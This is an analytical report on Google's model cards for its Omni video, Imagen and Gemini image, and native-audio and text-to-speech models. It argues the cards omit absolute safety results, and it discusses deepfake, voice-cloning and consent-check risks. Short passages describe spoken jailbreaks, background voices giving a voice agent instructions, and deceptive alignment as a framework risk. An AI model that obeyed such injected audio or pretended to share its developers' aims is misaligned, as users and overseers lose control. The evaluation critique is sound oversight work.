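### The revisions of August and November

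Within six weeks, Google had met the condition for publishing Omni's quality results. According to Agentpedia, Google opened a preview for developers on 30 June 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* also offered the model to business customers. Even if a preview doesn't count as a full release, Google DeepMind's developer page listed the next version, Omni 1.1 Flash, as "stable" in August. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) reports that Omni 1.2 Flash became generally available to developers and businesses on 5 November.

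Google DeepMind's index gives only dates for the Omni cards of 27 August and 5 November, so it doesn't show whether the promised results appeared. According to Agentpedia's guide, the August card also covers Omni 1.1 Flash but describes the models' abilities without scores. This is weak evidence, because the guide mixes information from May and August and doesn't always specify which version it describes.

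Google's other pages don't settle the question. The August announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, has no evaluation results or safety findings. By late November, the product page claimed "exceptional results" in four of the five promised areas, leaving out image generation. That sentence includes no scores and names no competing models, but it may introduce a set of charts, in which case Google did publish at least some of the results. The page also repeats the May card's list of safety tests almost word for word, again without findings.

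There is no sign that Google has released speech editing. Agentpedia still described it as restricted in early September, and the August announcement doesn't mention it. Mediasat's account of Omni 1.2 Flash lists edits to products, backgrounds, lighting, weather and the shape of the frame, but not to speech. A release is unlikely, since Google would probably have advertised such a striking feature.

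Meanwhile, Google has added features that could do some of the same damage without editing any existing speech:

- Omni 1.1 Flash can continue an existing video, using up to 10 seconds of it as context. In one of Google's examples, the prompt specifies what a man in the scene says next. If this worked on real footage, a user could leave a politician's actual words intact and add a false statement after them.
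- According to the product page, users can replace the person in a video with a character from an image, who will match the original "motion and dialogue". Somebody could film themselves talking and put another person's face on the result.
- Omni 1.2 Flash has more natural dialogue, tighter lip-sync and separate control over each speaker, according to Mediasat. It also accepts "audio cues" as references, whereas Google Cloud listed audio as unsupported for Omni 1.1 Flash. Mediasat doesn't specify whether a cue can be a recording of someone's voice.

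Google may well block these uses when the person is real, but it doesn't say so in the August announcement or on the product page. The Omni cards would be the obvious place to report tests of these features, because a restriction on changing speech achieves much less if users can generate new speech for the same person.

Omni's remaining safeguards mostly limit who can use it or help people identify its videos. Agentpedia, citing Google's help pages, reports a minimum age of 18 and possible restrictions on avatars and video editing in some countries. Besides the SynthID watermark, videos from the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube carry C2PA Content Credentials, a signed record of how a file was made. That record is stored in the file's metadata, so a screen recording or an upload to a site that strips metadata can remove it. The watermark is harder to remove, but viewers have to suspect a clip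 before they will check for it.

Access has also become cheaper and easier. Mediasat gives a price of $0.07 per second for Omni 1.2 Flash at standard resolution, so a developer pays about a dollar for a 15-second clip. Anyone with a Google account can make one for free in Google Vids, an online video editor.

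## Imagen 4 and the Gemini image models that followed it

Google's image cards contain even fewer safety results than its video cards. The Imagen 4 card of 20 May 2025 has one, a comparison with the previous model. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image have no content safety results and refer readers to the cards for general Gemini models. Results in those general cards can be hard to use, because Google often gives them only as changes from an earlier model.

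### The one result for Imagen 4

Google DeepMind reports that Imagen 4 "performed similar to or better than Imagen 3 across development safety evaluations". It doesn't give the number of prompts or either model's violation rate, or say whether safety filters were on. "Similar" could include a slightly higher violation rate, and readers can't tell on which tests Imagen 4 was similar and on which it was better.

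The result also comes from the development evaluations, which developers can tune a model to pass. Google reports no findings from the more independent assurance evaluations, including those on child safety and representation.

The comparison with Imagen 3 may not cover everything Imagen 4 can do. Imagen 4 accepts images as well as text, while Google's card for Imagen 3 lists only text as input. If Google ran the same prompts through both models, the comparison didn't test what happens when a user uploads a photograph of a real person. Google may have tested that separately, but the Imagen 4 card doesn't mention it.

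Google explained in much more detail how it measured Imagen 4's speed than how it tested the model for child safety. It ran all 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, a public test set, through each model with an API and took the median delay. For other models, it timed 10 images by hand or used a published estimate.

The card is also vague about safeguards. Google writes that mitigations after training "may include" filters on the finished product and tools such as the SynthID watermark, whereas in the Imagen 3 card it wrote "included".

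A reasonable explanation for the change is that safeguards depend on the product and the customer, as they do for Veo. Developers can choose how aggressively to filter sensitive content, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. "May include" is therefore probably accurate, but readers can't tell from it which safeguards apply to the images they see. Google could have listed the safeguards for each of its main products.

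Google Cloud also warns developers that Imagen's pictures may perpetuate stereotypes or discriminate against certain groups. But the limitations in the Imagen 4 card are all about quality, such as trouble counting objects, getting their relative sizes right, and depicting actions.

### What Google had found for Imagen 3

Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) is the technical report on the baseline model for this comparison. Its main content safety results are also relative to an earlier model, Imagen 2. In development tests with the recommended filters on, Imagen 3 had violation rates "similar to, or better than" those of Imagen 2. In the assurance evaluations, it had fewer violations in total, and every policy area either improved or stayed within the margin of error.

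Google must have had violation rates to calculate a margin of error, but it didn't publish them for either model. Readers can trace Imagen 4's result back through two generations but still can't tell how often any of the three models broke a rule. The report is far more precise about quality, for which Google collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people.

The results on bias are much better. The test, which Google later adapted for Veo, used 100 images for each of 140 professions, or 14,000 in total. The assurance team used the Monk scale for skin tone, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

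| Share of images | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived as women, where gender was clear | 30% | 36% |
| Under 35, among perceived women | 94% | 86% |
| Under 35, among perceived men | 64% | 60% |

Imagen 3 did better than Imagen 2 on most of these measures, but it was still heavily skewed. The two darkest skin tones appeared in only about 42 of the 14,000 images, assuming Google classified all of them. The model also made women look younger than men, and the gap between the shares of women and men who looked under 35 shrank only from 30 percentage points to 26.

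The developers ran their own bias test, which used general prompts asking for people and measured how often all the images for one prompt fell into the same category. Imagen 2 produced only men or only women for half of the prompts, and Imagen 3 did so for about 15%. An overall average would miss this problem, since a model that always drew male doctors and female nurses could still produce an even split of men and women. But the share of people who looked 30 or younger moved further from an even split, from 55.6% to 58.2%, although Google describes the results as improved or maintained.

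Google also tested for dangerous capabilities under the headings self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity. It checked whether Imagen 3 could help with fraud, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), fooling image recognition systems, and hiding messages inside images. Its examples included fake login pages, phishing alerts, credentials, signatures and malicious QR codes. These tests suit an image generator better than the headings suggest, because a criminal can directly use a convincing picture of a login page.

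Google found "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" compared with what criminals already had, such as open-source image generators or an online image search. This means that Google thought the fakes added little to the existing danger, not that Imagen 3 failed to make them. The comparison with image search is not very convincing, since a search can find an existing badge but can't make a new one with a chosen name and face.

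Little of this testing appears in the Imagen 4 card:

| Test | Imagen 3 report | Imagen 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Development tests of content safety | Similar to or better than Imagen 2 | Similar to or better than Imagen 3 |
| Assurance tests of content safety | Fewer violations than Imagen 2 | Mentioned, no result |
| Bias and representation | Percentages for skin tone, gender and age | Mentioned, no result |
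| Dangerous capabilities | No evidence, compared with existing tools | Not mentioned |
| Red teaming | Described, no figures | Mentioned, no result |
| External evaluations | Described, no findings | Not mentioned |

The brevity of model cards doesn't explain the missing entries. The short model card for Imagen 3, in an appendix to the report, mentions both the external evaluations and the finding on dangerous capabilities. The Veo 3 card, published three days after the Imagen 4 card, also includes findings on dangerous capabilities.

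Repeating the Imagen 3 test became more important with Imagen 4, because Google advertises the newer model's "improved spelling and typography" and a fake login page or ID card needs legible, correctly spelled text. Google may have decided that the Imagen 3 result still applied.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash Image

Google then moved to image models within the Gemini family. Google DeepMind's index lists a joint card, dated 26 September 2025, for the first of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. An earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated 26 June, covers only the general model. It doesn't include what Google added for the image model in September, but it does show how Google reports safety results for Gemini models.

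In June, Google gave the results of its automated safety tests as changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A positive number means more violations:

- Text replies to text prompts: +8.7%
- Text replies in multiple languages: +1.55%
- Text replies to prompts with images: +12.9%

The last of these tests, which Google calls "Image to Text Safety", covers what the model writes after a user gives it a picture. Because the card later came to cover an image generator, readers could easily mistake this for a test of whether the model draws forbidden pictures, but the June model could output only text.

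Google deserves credit for publishing results that had become worse. Staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious", mostly in response to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative writing. Google doesn't say how many fell into each group, though, and the minor violations still count. In the separate assurance evaluations, the model performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety.

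### Gemini 3 Pro Image

The card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, from November 2025, has no such results. Google DeepMind lists the types of test and the kinds of forbidden content, then refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for "additional" details on content safety. Google also states that it keeps refining its automated tests to reduce false positives and negatives. Similar wording introduced a table of results in the June card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google seems to have kept the introduction here and left out the table.

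Results for Gemini 3 Pro would be useful background, because the image model is built on it and may have inherited some of its behaviour. But they can't replace tests of the images it generates. A model might refuse to write a hateful joke and still draw a hateful cartoon when the request sounds innocent. Filters that catch forbidden words may also miss the same content in an image.

Google tested image quality by having people compare Gemini 3 Pro Image with four other models on 16 kinds of task. It turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players and go up when a model beats a rival. For text rendering, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1198 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 997. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the newer model would win about three comparisons in four.

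Some of the tasks are relevant to safety. Better text in images makes fake documents more convincing, a risk Google had considered worth testing for in Imagen 3. The quality prompts also covered "virtual try on", changing the clothes of a person in a photograph. People could try to use this to make sexualized pictures of someone without their consent. Google's rules forbid sexually explicit content, but the card doesn't show how well the model and its filters enforce them when a user uploads a real photograph.

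Google also checked that the new model didn't do noticeably worse on popular uses of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google evidently knows a lot about what people ask its image models to do. A sample of those requests would be a good basis for measuring how often ordinary users get a harmful picture. If Google made this measurement, it didn't publish it in the card.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and the missing base rate

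In the February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind again gives no content safety results and refers readers to the card for the parent model, Gemini 3 Flash. On the image model's product page, it says it evaluates content safety, "including child safety, and representation". The card doesn't mention tests of representation, although it recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes", where the choice of people matters a great deal. The card's quality tests include a measure of diversity, but it concerns the style of non-photographic images.

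The card has two versions, a PDF and a web page, both dated the same month. The PDF, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), lists only images as output, while the web page lists images and text. The PDF's description of the model mentions both, so the omission of text is probably a mistake. The safety sections are the same.

The reference leads to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which compares that model with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Violations fell by 3.1% for text replies to text prompts and by 2.3% for text replies to prompts with images. They rose by 0.1% in the multilingual test, an increase Google calls non-egregious. These results are for written answers, so readers can learn little from them about the pictures that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image makes. Readers also can't tell how often Gemini 3 Flash fails on written answers, because the figures are only changes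 from the earlier model.

To see why, take the fall of 2.3% and assume that Google means percentage points, as it apparently did in the June 2025 card. The new model's violation rate is then the old model's rate minus 2.3 points, and Google doesn't give the old rate. Here are two possibilities, with invented starting rates:

| Per 1,000 test prompts | Old rate of 3% | Old rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
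| Violations by the earlier model | 30 | 300 |
| Violations by the new model | 7 | 277 |
| New violation rate | 0.7% | 27.7% |
| Reduction in violations | 77% | 8% |

Google would report a change of -2.3% in both cases, even though in the first it has fixed most of the problem and in the second the new model still breaks the rules on more than a quarter of the prompts. Readers can work out only that the old rate was at least 2.3%, so the new one is between 0% and 97.7%.

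Unlike a reported fall in violations, a reported rise sets a minimum above zero for the newer model's rate. If violations rose by 12.9 points between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newer model's rate on that test must have been at least 12.9%, because the older model's rate can't have been below zero. That minimum is for replies the automated test flagged, some of which were false positives. Subtracting the later improvement of 2.3 points wouldn't give a reliable minimum of 10.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, because Google changes its tests between cards and warned in June 2025 that the results weren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

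Google's figures for Imagen 3 show how much a base rate adds. The share of people in its images with the lightest skin tones fell by 12 points, from 71% to 59%. From the 12-point drop alone, readers would have known that the model had improved, but not that most of the people in its images still had light skin.

Relative scores are useful to developers, who need to know whether a change made a model better or worse and can find out by comparing versions on the same prompts. Elo scores are also relative, and they work well for quality because customers mainly want to know which model is best. For safety, people need to know how often a model produces something harmful, because a model that is safer than its predecessor may still not be safe enough.

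Google might worry that the public would misread an absolute violation rate, since the rate depends so much on the prompts. It could address this fair concern by describing the prompts next to the figure, without publishing the prompts themselves and helping people get around the safeguards. If Google published even one earlier model's violation rate on the same test, readers could use the reported change to calculate the new model's rate.

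### Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the June card for the smallest model in the family, has the largest gap between quality and safety reporting. It compares two settings of the model with eight others on 13 kinds of task and gives all 130 scores with their margins of error, but it has no content safety scores.

Google published unflattering quality results. A rival that the card lists as "GPT 2", presumably OpenAI's image model, beat Flash-Lite Image on all 13 tasks. Google's own Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also did much better at editing text, scoring 1107 points against 961 for Flash-Lite with its "thinking" mode on. Customers can use these figures to decide whether a cheaper model is good enough, but they have no similar figures for judging its safety, although a smaller model might be worse at recognizing harmful requests.

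Google DeepMind also checked popular uses of three earlier image models to confirm that Flash-Lite Image showed no noticeable regression, but it describes this as a test of image quality. It doesn't say that the model showed no safety regression, although it included a brief statement to that effect for Veo 3.1 Lite.

For further details on content safety, the card refers readers to the parent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* in turn refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the parent's limitations and acceptable uses. The rules on acceptable use may well be the same for all these models, but the limitations are less likely to be, since Flash-Lite is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro.

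### Nano Banana 2.1

Google's newest image model card, for Nano Banana 2.1, is dated 6 October 2026. According to Finance.ua's Russian-language news report, *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*, the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and replaces Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. It renders text more accurately, keeps characters more consistent and can work from up to 14 reference images. It still misplaces some objects, and small text can be blurry at the lowest resolution the report mentions.

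Finance.ua reports no safety results, but this is only weak evidence that the card contains none, because a short news item about features and prices could easily leave them out. The improvements make safety results more important. Consistent characters are useful for illustrating a story, but also for making a series of fake pictures of one person. The price of an image at that resolution has fallen from about 6.7 cents to 3.4 cents, so it costs less to make fakes in bulk.

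If Google again relied on the parent's card, readers will have to go through several cards to find out how it tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for its approach to safety evaluation, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. Google last updated that card in December 2025, almost ten months before the Nano Banana 2.1 card. Google may report newer results in later cards, but the description of the tests would still come from the card of a general model three generations back.

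The Gemini 3.6 Flash card includes one limitation relevant to an image generator. Google DeepMind says it is still working to improve the model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Nano Banana 2.1 may have inherited this weakness, or its extra filters may catch the resulting pictures. Google would have to test the image model itself with jailbreak prompts to find out.

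## The native-audio Gemini models

A native-audio model takes in speech and produces it directly. Older voice assistants usually chained three systems, one to turn speech into text, one to write a reply, and one to read the reply aloud. A single model can respond faster and pick up things that a transcript leaves out, such as a hesitant or angry tone. But tests that use written prompts and replies show less about such a model, because they leave out how the user and the model sound.

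Google's cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Audio (June and August 2026) list some types of safety tests but give no content safety results. For most other safety matters, they refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which can't generate speech.

### Gemini 2.5 native audio

Google announced native audio output for Gemini 2.5 in May 2025. The announcement, "Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent models are getting even better", refers readers to an updated card for the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audio version never got its own entry in Google DeepMind's index. Google DeepMind's documentation for cloud customers refers them to the Gemini 2.5 Flash card and the Gemini 2.5 technical report for the company's approach to safety.

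The card of 26 June 2025 lists audio among the model's inputs but text as its only output. Its automated content safety tests cover only written prompts, multilingual prompts and prompts with images, and it reports no results for spoken requests or replies. Google DeepMind says its assurance evaluations look at "modality-specific risk areas" but doesn't name any. It reports that content safety was similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. That comparison can't show much about generated speech, because the technical report lists only text and images as outputs of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

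That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out nine days before the June card and lists audio as an output of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only in a preview or experimental release. The card probably left speech out because it described the generally available model. According to the report, Google had built Gemini 1.5 to understand audio, then trained Gemini 2.5 to generate it as well, for reading text aloud and for conversation. The audio training data covers more than 200 languages. The report also discusses safety evaluations for the model series, so Google could also report tests of speech there.

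Google revised the card on 26 September 2025 to add an image model. It may also have added something about speech, but this can't be checked from the June text. Either way, the card was soon out of date. Android Central's *Google's upgraded Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio model makes AI more conversational* reports that Google put a newer version into Gemini Live and Search Live, the voice features in the Gemini app and Search. Google labels its last preview of the model "12-2025", but the index still dates the card to September.

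### Scores for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live holds spoken conversations and can also take in video. In the card of 26 March 2026, Google DeepMind compares it with the December 2025 version of the 2.5 model on three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Flash Live, high thinking | Flash Live, minimal thinking | 2.5 Native Audio, high thinking | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge | Following instructions and staying consistent in long conversations | 36.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% | Scale AI |
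| Big Bench Audio | Answering questions about recordings | 95.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% | Artificial Analysis |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | Making a series of linked function calls to book travel | 90.8% | Not given | 71.5% | Google |

"Thinking", the reasoning a model does before it replies, made a large difference to Flash Live's results. On Big Bench Audio, it came second of eight entries with high thinking and last with minimal thinking. A companion document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), shows that Flash Live with minimal thinking scored barely higher than the 2.5 model's 69% on this test, but nearly double its 13.9% on Audio MultiChallenge.

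Developers of voice products have good reason to choose minimal thinking, since long pauses are awkward in conversation. But Google doesn't say which thinking setting it used for its safety tests. With less reasoning, the model might also be worse at detecting harmful requests.

The 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge was the best score in Google's chart, slightly ahead of the 34.7% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5. The benchmark tests whether a model keeps following instructions as a conversation goes on. It doesn't test safety rules specifically, but a score this far from 100% has some bearing on safety, because a company that tells its voice agent never to discuss medication needs it to still follow that rule ten minutes into a call.

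Google DeepMind names three kinds of safety test in the model card and mentions red teaming, but reports no results from either. Outside companies ran two of the three capability tests, whereas the only safety teams identified in the card are internal. The companion document has no safety results either.

Google turned the written prompts in ComplexFuncBench into synthetic speech so that it could use the benchmark with an audio model. It could do the same with the written prompts from its content safety tests and report whether the model breaks the rules more often when requests are spoken than when they are written. Synthetic voices wouldn't cover every accent or tone, but they would be a reasonable start.

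### What the Gemini 3 Pro card says about audio

The Flash Live card and both versions of the 3.5 Audio card refer readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for risks and mitigations. Gemini 3 Pro, their parent model, accepts audio, so tests of how it responds to spoken prompts would be useful background. However, the card's content safety results cover the same three kinds of prompt as the 2.5 Flash card:

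- Text replies to text prompts: 10.4% fewer violations than Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Text replies in multiple languages: 0.2% more
- Text replies to prompts with images: 3.1% more

Google calls both increases non-egregious. It also reports that human red teamers found content safety similar to or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety. Google doesn't say whether the red teamers used spoken prompts. They can't have tested spoken replies, because Gemini 3 Pro produces only text.

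The known limitations are hallucinations (made-up content) and occasional slowness or timeouts, none of which is specific to speech. Google names two main risks, jailbreaks and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". The second matters for voice assistants because people tend to speak in many short turns. Google doesn't explain whether the model becomes less useful as a conversation goes on, less safe, or both. Testing whether Flash Live still refuses harmful requests after half an hour of talk would be more informative than the reference to Gemini 3 Pro.

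Some mitigations, such as the product-level "safety filtering" Google lists, may also work differently for speech. A filter built for text needs a transcript to check a spoken reply, and an error in the transcript could let a forbidden reply through. In a live conversation, the user may also hear the start of a sentence before a filter has checked the end. The audio cards should discuss these problems, since cards for text-only models have no reason to.

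### The two versions of the Gemini 3.5 Audio card

The June 2026 card covers Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which listens to speech in one language and speaks a translation in another. The card describes how Google DeepMind tested the model but gives no scores from those tests. Google DeepMind used an automatic metric to find and classify translation errors, measured delay both at the start of a session and word by word, and checked the generated speech for choppiness, distortion and "voice drift", where a voice gradually changes during a session.

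The August version, by Google DeepMind, replaces these descriptions with links to separate pages on methods. The main changes are:

| | June 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Live Translate | Live Translate, Transcribe and Transcribe Live |
| Capability results in the card | None | None |
| Safety tests named | Development evaluations; reviews before release, including human evaluation of the final model | Development evaluations; human evaluations by specialist teams; reviews before release |
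| Red teaming | Not mentioned | Mentioned, no findings |
| Content safety policies | No entry | Reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Content safety results | None | None |
| Faults in translated voices | May shift after long pauses, "change gender" or get stuck on one voice | May shift after long pauses or get stuck on one voice |
| Description of the spoken output | "immediate, human-like" | "immediate" |

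The sentence that mentions red teaming refers to "Gemini 3.5 Audio", the collective name for all three models, so readers can't tell whether Google red-teamed the translation model, the transcription models or all of them. The same sentence appears in the Flash Live card, and it gives no detail about what the testers tried.

Google doesn't explain why it dropped the warning that voices may change gender. The August card doesn't report a fix, and neither version says how often the fault occurred. If the translated voice changes from female to male partway through a conversation between a woman and a man, a listener may attribute the woman's words to the man. Someone who reads only the August card would know that voices can shift, but not that Google had warned two months earlier that they may change gender.

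For the two transcription models, Google lists the general limitations of Gemini 3 Pro, including hallucinations. A chatbot's hallucinations are usually false facts, but a transcription model can insert a sentence that nobody said and attribute it to a real person. Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) reports that Google was adding Transcribe to products including Gmail, Docs and its phone keyboard on the day of the revised card. The card doesn't give a hallucination rate, which would be useful to users of those products.

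Both versions do warn that the translation model's language detection "can struggle with non-native accents". This warning is useful because it tells developers that the model will serve some people worse than others, but neither card says which accents are affected or by how much. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards partly to report such differences, and accents are easier to test than many other things because recordings can be labelled with the correct language.

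### Risks particular to speech

Google forbids six kinds of content, including hateful content, in speech as well as text. Speech also brings risks that these rules don't describe, and OpenAI's published voice tests cover some of these risks.

A user could deliberately make a model **imitate a real person's voice**, for example to call that person's parents and ask for money. A native-audio model could also do this by accident, because it takes the user's voice as input and generates speech, so it could in principle slip into the user's voice. Google tested Live Translate for voice drift, a related problem, but as a measure of quality. A safety test would check whether the new voice resembles a real person's. According to the card, Live Translate can also get stuck on one voice when several people speak, which suggests that it normally gives them different voices. Neither version of the card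 specifies how closely a translated voice is supposed to match the speaker's own.

**Identifying a speaker.** Someone could play a model a recording of an anonymous caller and ask who is speaking. This is easy to test with recordings of public figures, as long as what they say doesn't reveal who they are. The test should also include requests the model ought to answer. For instance, if a speaker introduces herself by name, a good transcript will include the name.

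**Inferring traits from a voice.** A voice carries clues about a person's age, origin, health and mood. An employer could play a recorded interview to a model and ask where the applicant grew up or whether she sounds depressed. She could lose the job even if the answer is wrong. A blanket ban on such inferences wouldn't make sense, though, because a translation model has to work out which language it is hearing, and an assistant should probably notice that a caller is distressed. In the cloud documentation for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind advertises a feature called Affective Dialog "for understanding user emotions". The June 2025 card doesn't mention the feature or say what the model should do with its inferences.

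The Flash Live card comes closest to this subject in its capability section. Google DeepMind says Big Bench Audio measures "accent/language identification", among other skills. The chart labels the benchmark "Speech Reasoning", which fits that description poorly, and there is no separate score for accents. If the description is right, Google reported accent recognition as part of an achievement without discussing how people could misuse it.

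**Emotional reliance.** People may come to depend on a model for company or comfort in a way that harms them. This can happen with text, but a warm voice that responds to the user's mood could make it more likely. The ban on promoting suicide covers only the most extreme cases. Emotional reliance is also the hardest of these risks to test before release, because it develops over weeks. Google could still check how a model responds when a lonely user asks it to be their partner or says they have stopped seeing friends.

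A user may be able to jailbreak a model by changing how a request sounds, for example by whispering it, singing it or mixing languages. Google also says that Live Translate may not ignore all background audio. If a voice agent that can make bookings has the same weakness, a voice from a television or from someone across the room could give it instructions. This is a practical risk because Flash Live is good at acting on what it hears, with a score of 90.8% on function calls.

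| Risk | Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Audio, June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a real voice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Voice drift tested for quality, no result | Voices may shift; no safety test |
| Identifying a speaker | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Inferring traits | Not mentioned | Accent identification described as a skill | Only trouble detecting the language of non-native speakers | Same as June |
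| Emotional reliance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Spoken jailbreaks | Red teaming named, nothing on speech | Red teaming mentioned, nothing on speech | Reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card | Red teaming mentioned; reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card |

The reference to Gemini 3 Pro helps a little with the last row, because Google admits there that jailbreaks are still "an open research problem". Google also forbids uses that involve misrepresentation, which should cover most voice fraud, but a rule for users won't deter fraudsters.

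Google says its lists of safety tests are incomplete, so it may have tested for any of these risks. The absence of a result isn't evidence that the models do badly. But a developer who wants to use Flash Live in a helpline, for example, has only their own tests to rely on.

### Text-to-speech, fixed voices and copied voices

The text-to-speech models pose fewer kinds of risk. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview*, the developer page for the April 2026 model, lists text as the only input and audio as the only output. The model therefore can't identify a speaker, be jailbroken through speech or copy a recording, so the main danger is that the speech it produces is convincing.

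In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, Meshram and Gubin (2026) report that the model scored an Elo of 1,211 on a leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, based on thousands of blind comparisons by listeners. Developers can set a speaker's pace, tone and accent, and use tags in the text to change the delivery mid-sentence. The model supports more than 70 languages. On safety, Meshram and Gubin describe the SynthID watermark and refer readers to the model card. The index lists a joint card for this model and Flash Live, dated the same day as the announcement. The safety results described above as missing were absent from the March version of the card, which covered only Flash Live, and Google may have added some when it extended the card.

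Google watermarks all audio from both 3.1 models, which is a useful safeguard for recordings that spread online. The watermark is much less useful in a phone scam, where the victim hears the voice once, usually has no file to check, and has to decide within minutes whether to send money. It also doesn't address emotional reliance, since the user already knows the voice is artificial, or the use of voices to identify people.

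The cloud documentation for Gemini 2.5 Flash lists 30 voices. Google presents them as a matter of quality, but a fixed list can also prevent some abuse by making imitation harder, because a user can't simply ask for a particular person's voice. This protection is incomplete unless the model reliably stays in the chosen voice. A good test would be to compare the generated speech with the chosen voice throughout many long conversations and report how often it moved away from that voice or towards the user's.

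Google went beyond fixed voices with the Gemini 3.8 models of September 2026. The 3.8 Audio card, dated 24 September in the index, covers two models for live conversation and two for text-to-speech. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, describe the live models as "built for natural conversation". Rechis and Cowen (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, call the text-to-speech models Google's most expressive audio models yet.

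NDTV Profit's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS With Custom Voice Creation* reports that the larger text-to-speech model can copy a voice from a 30-second recording. Users can also choose from more than 2,000 ready-made voices or describe a new one, including its accent. The model came first on Hume AI's voice design benchmark, with a score of 71.4. The article reports no safety results, but it is about product features, so their absence shows little about the model card.

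Thirty seconds of speech is easy to get from recordings of anyone who has given an interview or posted a video, so Google's safeguards are important. NDTV Profit reports that users must have the necessary rights to the voice, that Google verifies consent, and that the audio carries SynthID and C2PA credentials. Consent verification is the most important safeguard because it can prevent a fake from being made, while SynthID and C2PA help people recognize one afterwards.

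How much protection it gives depends on how it works, which NDTV Profit doesn't explain. A box that the user ticks would stop almost nobody. Cheating would be much harder if the person had to read out a new, randomly chosen sentence for Google to compare with the recording, though a fraudster might still produce that sentence with another voice-copying tool. Google could measure the failure rate by having testers try to copy the voices of colleagues who had not agreed to it, first with ordinary recordings and then with synthetic ones, and counting how many attempts got through.

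Users who can't pass the consent check for recordings may also try describing the voice they want. Google lets them specify accents, roles and other vocal characteristics in ordinary language, so someone could ask for a voice like a well-known actor's without uploading anything. The check wouldn't catch this. Google would need a separate test in which people who know the actor's voice listen to the results and say whether they recognize it.

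## Which cards cite the Frontier Safety Framework, and on what grounds

Google's cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio cite the Frontier Safety Framework, but their verdicts come from tests of general Gemini models that can't speak. Google tested Veo 2 and Veo 3 directly for some of the same dangers without naming the framework. The cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 Lite, and the first card for Gemini Omni Flash, have neither a framework verdict nor results from such tests.

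### The framework's versions and risk domains

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the framework, the first from May 2024 and the latest from April 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the first two. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the original covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes the February 2025 version as addressing misuse and deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

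Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025. Its main addition was a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), this CCL builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google therefore had no CCL for manipulation when it released Veo 3 in May 2025, although fake videos seem most relevant to that domain.

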